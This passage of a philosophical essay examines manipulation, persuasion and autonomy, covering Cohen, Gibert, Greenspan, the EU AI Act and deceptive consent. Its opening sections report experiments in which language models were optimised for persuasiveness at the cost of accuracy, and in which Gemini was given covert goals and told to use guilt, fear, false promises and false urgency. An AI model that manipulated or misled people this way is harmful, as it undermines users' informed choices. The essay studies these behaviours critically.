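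Models were most persuasive when researchers told them to concentrate on facts and evidence. They then shifted opinion by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 points when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling them to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than telling them only to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

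The researchers also trained a model to predict how much a reply would change a participant's mind. At each turn, the system wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change the participant's mind most, without regard to accuracy. The table shows how this and some other changes affected persuasion and the share of accurate claims, both in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
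|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness (open-source models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (same models) | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling one model to use invented information, rather than just facts and evidence | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

An automated checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the claims accurate overall. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Yet telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as some evidence that the falsehoods were a by-product of the effort to persuade rather than the reason it succeeded. Producing falsehoods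 in this way is closer to Klenk's carelessness than to lying.

Someone who changes her mind after hearing twenty relevant facts may or may not be responding to reasons, depending on why a large number of claims persuades. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers held it to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a listener finds convincing. In either case she is judging the claims. But she might also treat the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, which would partly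 replace her judgment. The data do not show which explanation is right.

The participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were inaccurate. They were therefore relying on the persuader's word, which is why its indifference to truth matters. Tsai's worry about crowding out also applies. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI may have left people less opportunity to think of objections. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

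Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, looked for manipulation more directly. The Google DeepMind team ran nine studies on public policy, investments and health supplements, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In two of the three conditions, participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal, such as winning their support for a policy. In one of these, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and false urgency. In the other, they told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. In the third condition, participants read cards that favoured one side.

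In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the first version contained at least one of the tactics, compared with 8.8% from the second. Both versions changed people's views on policy more often than the cards did, but the two versions did not differ significantly from each other. On investments, the first version was better at strengthening views that people already held, and on health it was better at reversing them. Appeals to guilt or fear tended to be associated with less change in people's views, and attacks on other groups with more. These last results are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons.

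The tactics that Akbulut and colleagues counted are mostly forms of deception and pressure. For Klenk, counting them would miss the main question, because a model that uses none of them may still choose its facts only for their effect. A better test of carelessness, based on Gorin's honest persuader, would be to show the system that one of its arguments is unsound and see whether it keeps using that argument.

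### Influence without an intention

The researchers in these experiments wanted the models to persuade people. But Graff considers social media feeds, where it may be impossible to find anyone with such an intention. In his example, Alice scrolls through her friends' party photographs and becomes dissatisfied with her quiet evenings. The feed then shows her an advertisement for concert tickets, and she buys two. An algorithm arranged this sequence because similar users had clicked on such advertisements in similar circumstances.

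According to Graff, manipulation, on the standard accounts, requires someone with a manipulative intention or attitude. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can have intentions, and its public statements are a poor guide to them. Perhaps none of its employees intended to manipulate anyone, and it is even more controversial to say that the algorithm did. But without this requirement, too many cases would count as manipulation. If Alice's friend Brandon had happened to invite her to the concert at the same moment, his message would have affected her in the same way, but he would not have manipulated her.

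Jessica Pepp and colleagues offer a way to separate the two cases. They propose that something counts as manipulation only if its tendency to have the influence in question helps explain why it happened. The feed meets this condition, but Brandon's message does not. Graff objects that nobody may be able to explain why a complex algorithm produced a particular result. That seems too pessimistic, because people can know that a company trained its algorithm to favour whatever gets clicks even if they can't follow the algorithm's calculations.

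Graff himself proposes that online influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained. He compares the influencer to a housing company whose neglected building collapses on its tenants. He doesn't mind whether people call this manipulation. On his account, autonomy requires that a person can act on good reasons and that her decisions fit her broader commitments and plans. If Alice has decided to spend her free evenings learning French, the concert may still be a good way to spend one of them. But if the feed keeps drawing her into plans that suit only her mood at the time, she has less control over how her life goes.

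Graff's view fits social media feeds better than an account based on attitudes does, and bears more directly on circumvention, because it depends on what happens to Alice rather than on what anyone at the company was thinking. But a feed can put her autonomy at risk without her losing it, so condemning the feed on his view doesn't settle whether her decision to buy the tickets was her own. Graff doubts that philosophers can find a precise test for wrongful online influence, and offers his two conditions as a guide to which platforms need closer investigation.

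## The view that no single line separates acceptable from unacceptable influence

Every test so far gives an odd result in some case. For example, the hiddenness test doesn't count the syringe as unacceptable influence, and the test of carelessness about reasons counts smiling at a clerk as unacceptable. Some philosophers conclude that no single line separates acceptable from unacceptable influence, so it is a mistake to look for one.

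Defenders of this view claim that manipulation has no sharp boundary, and also that the boundary, sharp or not, does not explain what is wrong with bad influence. These claims are easy to confuse, but neither implies the other. Nobody can name the day a child becomes an adult, for example, yet the difference matters a great deal to whether someone can consent to an operation. And it is usually clear whether someone spoke a lie or wrote it down, but this rarely affects how wrong the lie was.

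### Cohen's cluster of features

Cohen describes an ordinary morning full of what he considers manipulation. Someone wakes to an alarm clock set ten minutes fast, uses toothpaste that contains a whitener only to make it seem to clean better, tells a small daughter that dressing quickly will prove she is grown up, and sends a colleague a slightly overdramatic excuse for being late. Cohen doubts that any definition could cover cases this varied.

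Cohen's theory in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (2025) starts from the difficulty of separating argument from other kinds of influence. A surgeon's calm voice, for instance, may help a patient follow an argument and also make her more willing to accept it. Cohen argues that people usually find such mixtures unremarkable, but as certain features of the influence gradually change, they begin to see one person as operating another like a machine. He calls this metaphor "mechanification" and thinks that the concept of manipulation consists in seeing influence this way.

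"Manipulation" is therefore what philosophers call a cluster concept, in which no feature is necessary. The more of the relevant features an influence has, the closer it is to a typical case. Cohen lists ten. Four concern the influencer, namely what kind of intention he has, how strong it is, whether he acts for his own sake, and whether he uses the target as a means in a larger plan. Four concern the method, namely whether it acts on her mind, exploits a psychological vulnerability, bypasses or subverts her rational control, or lacks transparency. The last two are the effect on her and how little she would expect such influence in the situation. Felicia Ackerman similarly argued in 1995 that no single feature is necessary or sufficient for manipulation.

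The list helps explain why context matters. A surgeon who doesn't mention the pain and a car dealer who doesn't mention a rival's lower price are both withholding information to get a signature. But people expect dealers to promote their own cars, while they expect surgeons to warn them about serious risks. Smiling at the clerk has few of the listed features, and it has those only to a slight degree.

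As a guide to circumvention, however, the list fails to separate how manipulative an influence is from how far it takes a decision away from someone. Suppose one surgeon drugs a patient's water to earn a fee, and another does it because he believes his patient needs the operation. The first surgeon's influence has more of Cohen's features, but neither patient decides anything. Both cases are also clear, even if the boundary is blurred elsewhere.

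### Whether manipulation is typically bad

Many philosophers think manipulation is at least "pro tanto" wrong, meaning that it always counts against an act but can be outweighed. For example, if Irving manipulates Tonya into staying away from her abusive partner, her safety may outweigh the wrong of manipulating her. Marcia Baron defends the weaker view that manipulation is presumptively wrong, but that the presumption can disappear altogether, as it seems to when a footballer feints.

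Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, rejects even the claim that manipulation is inherently bad. He argues that no feature that makes an act wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case of manipulation. He also calls manipulation a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and understand one another where argument would fail or make things worse. For example, someone might use a little charm to put an insecure guest at ease. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen thinks manipulation seems bad only because its most extreme examples are bad.

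In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, Cohen (2025) answers the objection that treating a person like a machine must be disrespectful. Cohen argues that manipulation often serves respect, because politeness and the protection of people's privacy depend on it. A host who steers the conversation away from a guest's divorce is manipulating everyone at the table, and the guest may well be grateful.

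Cohen's examples show that people would get on worse without some of the influence he calls manipulation. But his argument about wrong-making features depends largely on how broadly he uses the word. If the members of a category have no feature in common, no common feature can make them wrong. The features that some members do have may still be harmful, and deceiving a patient about pain is no better because charming a guest belongs to the same category. Those who think manipulation is presumptively wrong can decline to call the charm manipulation, which would make much of the disagreement about how to use the word.

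### Dowding and Oprea's tests

Keith Dowding and Alexandra Oprea agree that manipulation comes in degrees, but they think it has a definite starting point. They hold that an influence is free of manipulation if it meets two conditions. The first, "Suitable Reasons", requires the influencer himself to regard the reasons he offers as suitable grounds for the conclusion. The second, "Testimonial Honesty", requires him to try to give relevant and truthful information, and not to hide anything pertinent to his intentions.

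The reasons need not be good. Someone who recommends a vaccine because none of her vaccinated friends has caught COVID-19 has weak evidence, but she isn't manipulating anyone if she finds it convincing. She would be if she used the argument while thinking it worthless. Dowding and Oprea also have a simple explanation of Gorin's Lucrative Suicide, in which James argues his cousin out of believing in God. James thinks his arguments against God's existence are sound, but he doesn't think they are a reason to die. The surgeon who doesn't mention the pain fails the honesty condition.

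Dowding and Oprea apply the conditions to a letter that truthfully told British taxpayers that nine out of ten people pay on time. The letter raised the payment rate by 4.5%. Susser and colleagues thought a similar message in Minnesota was plausibly manipulative because its purpose might have been hidden. Dowding and Oprea would also ask whether the officials responsible thought other people's payments were a suitable reason to pay. They think the letter plausibly passes.

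Arranging a situation without explanation, as when a cafeteria puts salad at eye level, offers no reasons and so cannot meet the conditions. Dowding and Oprea judge how manipulative such an arrangement is by imagining the influencer giving an honest account of what he did. More embarrassment indicates more manipulation. A cafeteria manager could easily admit to placing healthy food where people are likely to choose it. A supermarket might be more embarrassed to admit that it sells those shelves to the highest bidder, and a political party would be very unlikely to admit that it had redrawn voting districts to win more seats. Dowding and Oprea also ask whether the target would feel manipulated if she heard the explanation.

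The embarrassment test works badly for people who are hard to embarrass. T. M. Wilkinson criticised a rule that officials should adopt only policies they could defend in public, because some governments are comfortable defending extremely manipulative policies. The same criticism applies here. The target's reaction is a better guide to whether she has a complaint, but not to whether she decided for herself, as the case of the drinker and the articles about calories showed.

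Unlike Cohen, Dowding and Oprea can thus say exactly what it would take for an influence not to be manipulative. They leave the question of how much manipulation is too much partly to the people affected, since some care more about autonomy and others about welfare, and they expect the balance to vary between countries. They also want critics to compare a government's methods with the realistic alternatives, and to hold companies to the same standards. Anyone who objects to a public cafeteria promoting salad should be at least as worried about a private one promoting its most profitable cakes.

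### Gibert's argument that the wrong lies in other rights

Cohen disagrees with Dowding and Oprea about where manipulation begins. In "The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation" (2023), Sophie Gibert argues that settling this would not explain why any manipulation is wrong. She argues against what she calls the Reasoning View, the claim that manipulation is wrong because of what it does to someone's practical reasoning. In her abstract, which appears in Soziopolis' *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4* (2023), she traces this view to an idea she considers mistaken, that manipulating people is wrong when and because it prevents them from acting autonomously.

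Gibert's evidence is a series of cases in which one person makes another's reasoning worse without seeming to wrong him. *Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer 2024), an unpublished reply, describes several. A saleswoman shows a customer expensive suits first so that he will pay more for a sweater. A basketball player taunts her opponent about playing safe until he makes reckless moves. A negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity. Gibert thinks none of these acts is even pro tanto wrong.

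On her "Reductive View", manipulation is wrong only when it infringes one of a person's other rights against interference by influencing his practical reasoning in some way other than giving him additional reasons. In her example, Molly and Sue are friends who are both interested in Tom, who is not tall. Molly truthfully tells him that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested in him.

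Most people would say that Molly wrongs Tom. According to the Reasoning View, she does so by damaging his thinking about Sue. Gibert can't accept that explanation, because she believes the basketball player doesn't wrong her opponent even though she damages his thinking too. Gibert therefore needs a right that Molly infringes and the player doesn't, and she suggests that Tom has a right not to be misled. If so, infringing that right is the only wrong Molly does him, and calling her manipulative doesn't identify another.

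Parmer objects that Gibert has no general theory of people's rights against interference, and so introduces this right just when she needs it. Such a theory would also have to forbid misleading people while permitting manipulation, which Parmer thinks would be very difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry likewise says that we should have independent reason to believe in the rights. By that standard, the surgeon is a much easier case for Gibert than Molly, because we can establish patients' rights to control what happens to their bodies and to know the main risks of an operation without a theory of manipulation.

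Massimo Renzo criticises Gibert's view in "Manipulation and Practical Agency" (2025). His own account, on which manipulation turns a person's agency against itself, suggests why Gibert's explanation of Molly's offence may be incomplete. Molly needs Tom to think about what Sue wants, and she arranges for his thinking to mislead him. If this already uses him, it could be why he has a right not to be misled. The right would then depend on what manipulation does to reasoning, and Gibert's explanation would lead back to the view she rejects.

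Gibert can answer that the basketball player also uses her opponent's thinking against him. But an act that is normally wrong can be permissible in special circumstances. Parmer points out that the police owe a hostage taker no apology for locking him up, but this doesn't show that locking people up is acceptable by default. Parmer explains the permissible tricks of games and negotiations by the conventions of competition, which serve purposes that the competitors share. The conventions of boxing likewise make it permissible to punch an opponent in the ring.

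Given these replies, the Reasoning View remains tenable. But Gibert could say that the surgeon's lie is wrong because it infringes the patient's right to information. If that is why it is wrong, its wrongness is not evidence that the lie circumvented her agency.

### Greenspan on unfair terms

Patricia Greenspan locates the wrong of manipulation in the relationship between the manipulator and the person manipulated. In "The Problem with Manipulation" (2003), she argues that the manipulated person's complaint is about "unfair terms of social exchange", and compares it to a complaint about price-fixing. The manipulator takes more than a fair share of power over someone else's choice, whether by deceiving her or in some other way.

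One of her examples is a boss who presents every unpleasant task as a kinder alternative to something worse. A student described to her a version in which the staff also had to talk as if they had volunteered. Even if they aren't fooled, staff who have to treat the boss as a benefactor can't openly discuss who is doing what for whom, which makes the arrangement hard to challenge.

Whether influence is fair depends on the relationship. People let their friends cheer them up by steering the conversation towards happier topics, and they let teachers exaggerate their enthusiasm for a subject. Greenspan also describes "compensatory" manipulation, which makes up for existing unfairness. An employee whose boss ignores her suggestions might get one adopted by letting him think it was his own. A patient gives a surgeon a good deal of authority over how to operate, but not over which serious risks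 to tell her about before she agrees.

Greenspan's account explains why people can object to pressure even when it leads no one into a mistake, which was a problem for Noggle. A "fair share" of power is nearly as hard to define as manipulation, but Greenspan is trying to identify the target's complaint, not to give a definition. Her account is less useful for deciding whether someone's agency played its proper part. If a powerful colleague played the employee's trick on the boss, the boss would have more reason to resent it, but he would reach his decision in the same way.

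Greenspan says that manipulation can violate autonomy even when it fails. She imagines an administrator who always raises serious matters just before a colleague's class, with an agitation that is contagious. The colleague learns to see through this and refuses to agree on the spot. Greenspan holds that the administrator has still violated her autonomy by distracting her while she deliberated. It seems more accurate to say that he treated her badly but she still made her own decision.

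### Working without a definition

Anne Barnhill suggests a way to proceed without settling these disputes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks that for many purposes in applied ethics, people should identify the feature that makes an influence look manipulative, and then ask whether influence with that feature is a problem.

Sunstein describes an experiment that shows the advantage of this advice. In 2012, Facebook's data scientists altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive posts themselves, and users who saw fewer negative posts wrote fewer negative ones. On Barnhill's approach, the question is whether a company may try to change people's moods without telling them. An ethics committee could answer that without a definition of manipulation, while philosophers could argue at length about whether the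 experiment was manipulation. Similarly, when a hotel advertises a room for $200 and then adds $90 in compulsory fees, the troubling feature is that the advertised price leaves out the $90.

The advice works best where people agree that the feature is troubling. In the survival rate example, they can easily name the feature, which is that the surgeon chose the wording for its effect. But they disagree about whether it matters, so they need the theories again.

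Sunstein doubts that one definition of manipulation will cover every case, and thinks a manipulative act can be good, as when someone manipulates a spouse into avoiding a serious health risk. Still, *Evaluating Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) gives two reasons for considering manipulation generally wrong. Kantians can object that it deprives people of agency and insults their dignity. Those who judge acts by people's welfare can object that it displaces the choices of the people whose lives are affected.

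He proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he thinks an approximate definition is enough for this purpose, provided that it picks out the forms that governments ought to regulate. He applies the idea to deepfakes, artificial intelligence and "sludge", which means making something needlessly difficult to discourage people from doing it. For example, a company uses sludge when it lets customers subscribe with one click but makes them telephone to cancel. The right need not cover guilt trips between friends, whether or not philosophers classify them as manipulation. But lawmakers can't use the definition to decide which influences deserve regulation, because they have to decide that before they can draft it.

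### Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act

The European Union has passed a law of roughly this kind for AI systems. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act (2024) has applied since February 2025, when the European Commission also published guidelines on the Act's prohibitions. The guidelines do not bind the courts. The article prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system only if all of the following are true:

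- the system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones;
- their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially "by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision";
- they cause someone to make a decision that she would not otherwise have made;
- the result causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her or to others.

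The Act does not define "manipulative", but the guidelines say it covers techniques that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy and free choice. Judges and regulators must therefore decide what autonomy requires, which is what the philosophers disagree about. The Act's preamble does settle one disputed point, that influence need not be hidden to count as manipulative, because it includes techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist.

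Under the guidelines, a system can use "purposefully" manipulative techniques that nobody meant it to use, for example because it learned them during training, even though the word seems to require an intention. Under the preamble, nobody need have intended the harm either. On both points the law is closer to Graff, who asks what an influence predictably does to people, than to accounts that require a manipulator with a plan.

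The phrase about informed decisions closely follows the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. The guidelines take it to mean a substantial reduction in someone's ability to make an informed and autonomous decision. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and its significance depends partly on how severe it is, how long it lasts and how vulnerable the affected people are.

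None of the philosophical accounts requires harm, but Article 5(1)(a) does, and this considerably changes which influences it rules out. The guidelines conclude that a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking is unlikely to cause significant harm, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and outweighed by the health benefits. Article 5(1)(a) therefore permits the chatbot, even though effective subliminal influence is, on the strict view, one of the clearest ways to circumvent someone. The article protects people only from some of the harm that circumvention can do.

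The guidelines use several features together to separate manipulation from lawful persuasion. A persuasive system is open about its aims and how it works, provides relevant and accurate information, and helps people evaluate it and choose freely. It may appeal to emotion as well as reason. Manipulation is mostly covert and often exploits biases or vulnerabilities. Under the preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves prohibited. Because the guidelines combine openness, which is Susser and colleagues' concern, with accuracy, which is one of Noggle's ideals, they resemble Cohen's cluster more than any single test.

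Suppose a clinic's chatbot told patients about an operation's benefits and the risk of death, but left out the lasting pain so that more of them would agree. A regulator could argue that this was deceptive, that it seriously impaired the patients' ability to make an informed decision, and that the pain is a significant harm. The case would be much harder to prove if the chatbot gave every fact but always said "90 survive" rather than giving the number who die. The regulator would have to show that using one accurate description instead of another had appreciably impaired the patients' ability to decide, and that some of them would otherwise have refused.

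## Whether a choice based on false beliefs is still the person's own

A swindler deceives a woman into investing her savings and takes all of them. Alfred Mele argued in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) that she does not invest autonomously, and he has since defended the claim against critics. Nobody has drugged her or changed her values, and she may have compared the investment carefully with others. Mele holds that facts about a person's beliefs can be enough to make some of her actions nonautonomous.

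On the strict view, she made a bad decision but made it herself. A Kantian would agree with Mele that something has gone wrong with her choice, but would blame the swindler's use of her reasoning rather than her false belief. One way to test these answers is to ask what would change if she had formed the same false belief by accident.

### Doing something without knowing what it is

Mele's claim is easier to accept once it is clear which action he means. In one of his examples, Dan mentions a party without knowing it is meant to be a surprise. He mentions the party intentionally, but he does not intentionally ruin the surprise. Mele compares him to a man in Aristotle who passes something on without knowing it is a secret. That man did not voluntarily reveal a secret, so if people do freely only what they do voluntarily, he did not freely reveal a secret either.

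The investor can be described in the same way. She autonomously hands over a cheque, but she doesn't autonomously give her savings to a swindler, because she doesn't know she is doing so. The surgeon's patient autonomously signs a consent form, but she doesn't autonomously accept a 30-in-100 chance of lasting pain. This distinction removes much of the disagreement, since the strict view seems right that the patient signs autonomously, and its opponents seem right that she doesn't autonomously accept the risk of pain.

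It doesn't show that deception is special, though, since nobody deceived Dan. Sommers (2020), in *Commonsense Consent*, quotes the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who says that someone who sprinkles arsenic on his eggs, believing it is salt, acts completely involuntarily. Feinberg's point holds whether a murderer filled the salt cellar or a cook mixed up two jars. If the investor's choice is nonautonomous only because she doesn't know what she is doing, an honest adviser's mistake could make it nonautonomous too.

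### Stalin's skis and the monstrous raccoons

The philosopher Tom Dougherty describes two cases that differ only in whether one person withholds information from another. In both, Candace asks Courtney to store some antique skis that once belonged to Stalin. Courtney would never knowingly store a dictator's property. In the first case, Candace knows where the skis came from and that Courtney would object, but keeps quiet to get her agreement. In the second, neither of them knows where the skis came from. Courtney has the same thoughts in both cases and agrees both times.

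Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, explains how these cases can support what he calls the Standard View, that false beliefs and ignorance reduce autonomy however they arise. Suppose Courtney's agreement is not autonomous when Candace tricks her, and its autonomy depends only on facts about Courtney. Then her agreement isn't autonomous when Candace is innocent either, and her ignorance must be the cause.

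Taylor rejects the Standard View. He points to Canadian campaigners who oppose paying people for blood plasma because they think payment would make the supply smaller and less safe. Taylor considers these beliefs false, yet the campaigners choose their goals, make plans and carry them out, and they seem to be governing themselves. Similarly, Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions because they believe the Bible forbids them, while Catholics believe it doesn't. At least one group is wrong, but members of both can decide autonomously.

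Mele could accept all of this and say that the campaigners act autonomously when they write to the health minister but, if Taylor is right about plasma, not when they keep the supply low.

Taylor's central argument uses the example of Seamus, who grew up in Scotland, knew raccoons only from cartoons, and thought they were about four inches long. When he saw some ordinary raccoons in America, he called the police to report monsters. On the Standard View, Seamus was less than fully autonomous because raccoons are bigger than he thought. Taylor replies that whether Seamus directed himself depends on facts about Seamus, not facts about raccoons.

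This is convincing about Seamus's decision to pick up the phone, but less convincing about everything he did by making the call. A driver whose steering has failed is still turning the wheel, but whether she is directing the car depends partly on the car. Taylor replies that autonomy concerns decisions and attempts, not their success. He adds that if it did require success, many ordinary choices would not be autonomous. For example, someone who pays for a branded medicine, unaware that her insurance covers an identical generic, would not be buying it autonomously.

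### Three doctors

So far Taylor sounds like a defender of the strict view, but he thinks deception does reduce autonomy. He imagines a man with high blood pressure who will refuse any drug with sexual side effects, and three doctors who prescribe him a drug that has them:

- One doctor knows about the side effects and denies them so that he will take the drug.
- Another sincerely believes that there are none.
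- The third gives him a list that accidentally omits them. She knows this but is too lazy to mention it, and she doesn't care whether he takes the drug.

The patient ends up with the same false belief in both cases, but Taylor holds that only the lying doctor takes over his decision, because she has already settled what he will do and acts to bring it about. If he asked her directly about sexual side effects, she would lie again, whereas the lazy doctor would tell him the truth. So one person's autonomy can depend on what another person is thinking, provided that those thoughts are about the first person's thoughts.

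Taylor also mentions Arnon Keren and Ori Lev, who hold instead that false beliefs compromise autonomy but ignorance does not. This distinction is hard to apply to the surgeon's patient. If the surgeon doesn't mention lasting pain, the patient may simply not think about it, or she may assume that there won't be any.

### A lie that turns out to be true

An ordinary lie combines a false belief with an attempt to control someone. If a surgeon honestly repeats a misprint from a journal, the patient may form a false belief, but the surgeon hasn't tried to control her. A surgeon can also try to control a patient without giving her a false belief. Suppose that an operation never causes lasting pain, but a misprint has convinced the surgeon that it often does. The surgeon tries to deceive the patient by telling her that the operation doesn't cause lasting pain, which is true.

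If false beliefs are what damage autonomy, this patient's autonomy is intact. Taylor's conditions seem to imply that it isn't, because the surgeon meant to control her decision and she signed as a result. That is hard to believe, since she weighed a true claim against her own values and got the operation she agreed to. She was lucky that the claim was true, and her trust in the surgeon was misplaced, but these defects seem too small to make the decision someone else's.

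Taylor also has to explain why lying counts as controlling someone and arguing does not. An honest surgeon may want the patient to sign just as much as a lying one does, and the patient may sign because of what the honest surgeon says. The difference seems to be that an honest surgeon would have reported the pain if the evidence had shown it, while a lying surgeon would have denied it whatever the evidence showed, so the patient's decision depends on what the lying surgeon wants. If a misprint misleads her instead, her decision depends on a printer's error, which nobody made in order to influence her.

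A liar also has a reason to protect the false belief. If the patient says that a friend had pain after the same operation, an honest surgeon may recheck the figure and find the misprint, while a liar will think of something reassuring to say. The lie therefore leaves her with less chance of discovering the truth, a real loss of control that an honest mistake need not involve. But if she never thinks of asking, the surgeon's readiness to lie again affects her decision no more than Black's unused power affects Jones's.

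The lie and the misprint therefore do the same damage to her knowledge of what she is choosing. With the lie, her mistake also serves another person's purpose, and that person may stop her from correcting it. As with Renzo's argument, this difference has more to do with what the liar does to her than with how far the decision is her own.

### Consent and autonomy can come apart

Taylor argues that consent requires more knowledge than autonomy does, which is why doctors have to make sure a patient understands an operation even if an honest mistake would leave her autonomy intact. He describes a woman whose religion forbids deliberately breaking the skin. She agrees to a lung biopsy, thinking that it involves only a tube down her throat, and her doctor doesn't realise that she has misunderstood. Taylor thinks she autonomously tries to consent but fails, much as someone might fail to marry by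 saying the wrong words at the wedding.

A person can consent without doing so autonomously. Suppose a man would prefer to date Jack, but agrees to date Jill only because Jenny has falsely told him that Jack isn't interested. He has no false beliefs about Jill, so he has consented to date her. But Taylor holds that his consent lacks authority, because Jenny directed his choice.

A surgeon who sincerely repeats the misprint would therefore have an excuse for operating but not the patient's consent, at least if she agreed on the condition that she would have no lasting pain. A surgeon who lies would have neither an excuse nor her consent. Bromwich and Millum explain differently why lies invalidate consent. They distinguish a requirement that the person asking for consent disclose information from a requirement that the person giving consent understand, and trace the problem to deceptive disclosure.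 If they are right, a lie can invalidate the patient's consent because of what the surgeon did, whether or not the lie reduced her autonomy.

### How much a theory of autonomy should demand

This dispute matters in practice because people usually think they should respect an autonomous decision even when it is unwise. In *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, Pugh (2020) warns that a theory of autonomy with requirements that are too strict will deny authority to people whose decisions others ought to respect, while one with requirements that are too weak will give authority to harmful decisions that don't deserve it. Requiring all of a person's relevant beliefs to be true would be too strict, since it would let a doctor dismiss a refusal of treatment by saying that the patient's religion is false.

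Pugh's own theory connects autonomy with rationality. It divides autonomy into a decisional dimension, or how a person makes up her mind, and a practical dimension, or her ability to act on her decisions. He discusses informational manipulation and deception as forms of controlling influence, and considers the need for true beliefs again under the practical dimension.

On this division, there may be nothing wrong with how a patient decides when she relies on a misprint, because she has good evidence for her belief and nobody is controlling her. But she is badly placed to get what she wants, which is a life without pain. A patient who believes a lie has the same problem and is also under someone else's influence.

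Pugh also describes a legal rule that helps to limit which mistakes matter. Under the *Montgomery* ruling on medical negligence, a fact is material if it would probably matter to a reasonable patient in the same situation, or if the doctor should realise that it would matter to this particular patient. Lasting pain easily meets this standard.

### What people say about consent obtained by lying

Philosophers and judges generally hold that a lie about something decisive invalidates consent. Sommers tested whether other people agree. She recruited American adults online and gave them short stories in which someone lies about something he knows is decisive for another person, who then says yes. Participants rated how far the deceived person had consented, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much").

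In one story, Marvin is considering surgery for ankle pain and would refuse it if he had to pay for it himself. His doctor falsely tells him that his insurance will cover it. The 97 participants rated Marvin's consent 66.6 out of 100 on average, and 35% of them gave the maximum. Most participants also thought the deceived person had consented when the police lied about what they were searching for, when a researcher lied about the purpose of a study, and when a seller lied about termites. Sommers repeated five of the stories with a nationally representative sample, of whom 231 passed an attention check, and most people again thought the person had consented in each.

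Participants thought the lies were wrong. When 100 people read about a man who gets a woman to sleep with him by denying that he is married, they rated her consent at 77 and the wrongness of his behaviour at 85.

Participants may have taken "consent" to mean only saying yes, so Sommers tested this by comparing the lie about marriage with a threat to reveal an embarrassing secret. The woman says yes in both stories, and people in a pilot test had rated the lie and the threat about equally wrong. Yet the 111 participants in the main experiment rated the deceived woman's consent much higher than the threatened woman's. One of them wrote of the deceived woman that "she still had a choice, which she made". The table gives average ratings from four of the experiments.

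| Story | Consent rating (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Doctor lies about insurance, and Marvin agrees to ankle surgery | 66.6 |
| Surgeon lies about insurance, and Sophia agrees to bunion surgery | 42.1 |
| Sophia refuses bunion surgery, and the surgeon performs it anyway | 7.7 |
| Man lies about being married | 75.7 |
| Man threatens to reveal a secret | 31.4 |
| Man pretends to be his twin brother, the woman's boyfriend | 25.9 |

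Sophia's case, which 101 people judged, fits poorly with the claim that most people think deceived patients consent. Participants rated her consent far higher when the surgeon lied to her than when he ignored her refusal, but the average rating for the lie was still below the midpoint. Sommers also asked them to decide as jurors whether the surgeon had committed battery, meaning intentionally touching Sophia without her authorisation. Of those who read about the lie, 60% said yes, compared with 69% of those who read about the refusal, and the difference was not statistically significant. The results may differ from those for Marvin because Sophia tells the surgeon outright that she will refuse if she has to pay. Readers of Marvin's story learn that he feels this way, but not that he says so.

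### Why some lies matter more than others

The low rating for the man who impersonates his twin shows that people do think some lies prevent consent. Sommers considered whether these lies are about whatever matters most to the person who hears them, or about what the act essentially is.

She tested these explanations with 604 people, who each read one of three kinds of story. In one, Brett volunteers for a medical examination in front of students because he wants to help them learn. The professor lies either about whether the students will learn anything new or about which part of Brett's body he will examine. Participants thought the teaching mattered more to Brett than the body part did, but they saw less consent when the lie was about the body part. The other stories, about a tattoo and a purchase, followed the same pattern.

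This resembles an old legal distinction between fraud about the act itself and fraud about a reason for agreeing to it. Critics complain that nobody can clearly separate an act from the reasons for it. In a later chapter, *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, Sommers looks for a measure of what is essential that doesn't already depend on ideas about consent. She considers two tests from research on how people think about actions. The "by" test, which concerns whether it is natural to describe someone as doing one thing by doing another, predicts people's judgements of consent, but a test of what someone is "basically doing" does not.

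If the surgeon lied about lasting pain, the patient would still have the operation she agreed to, so many people would probably say she consented. That reasoning is hard to apply to autonomy. If autonomy means governing one's life by one's own values, the most serious mistakes should be those about what the person cares about most, which is the teaching for Brett and the pain for the patient.

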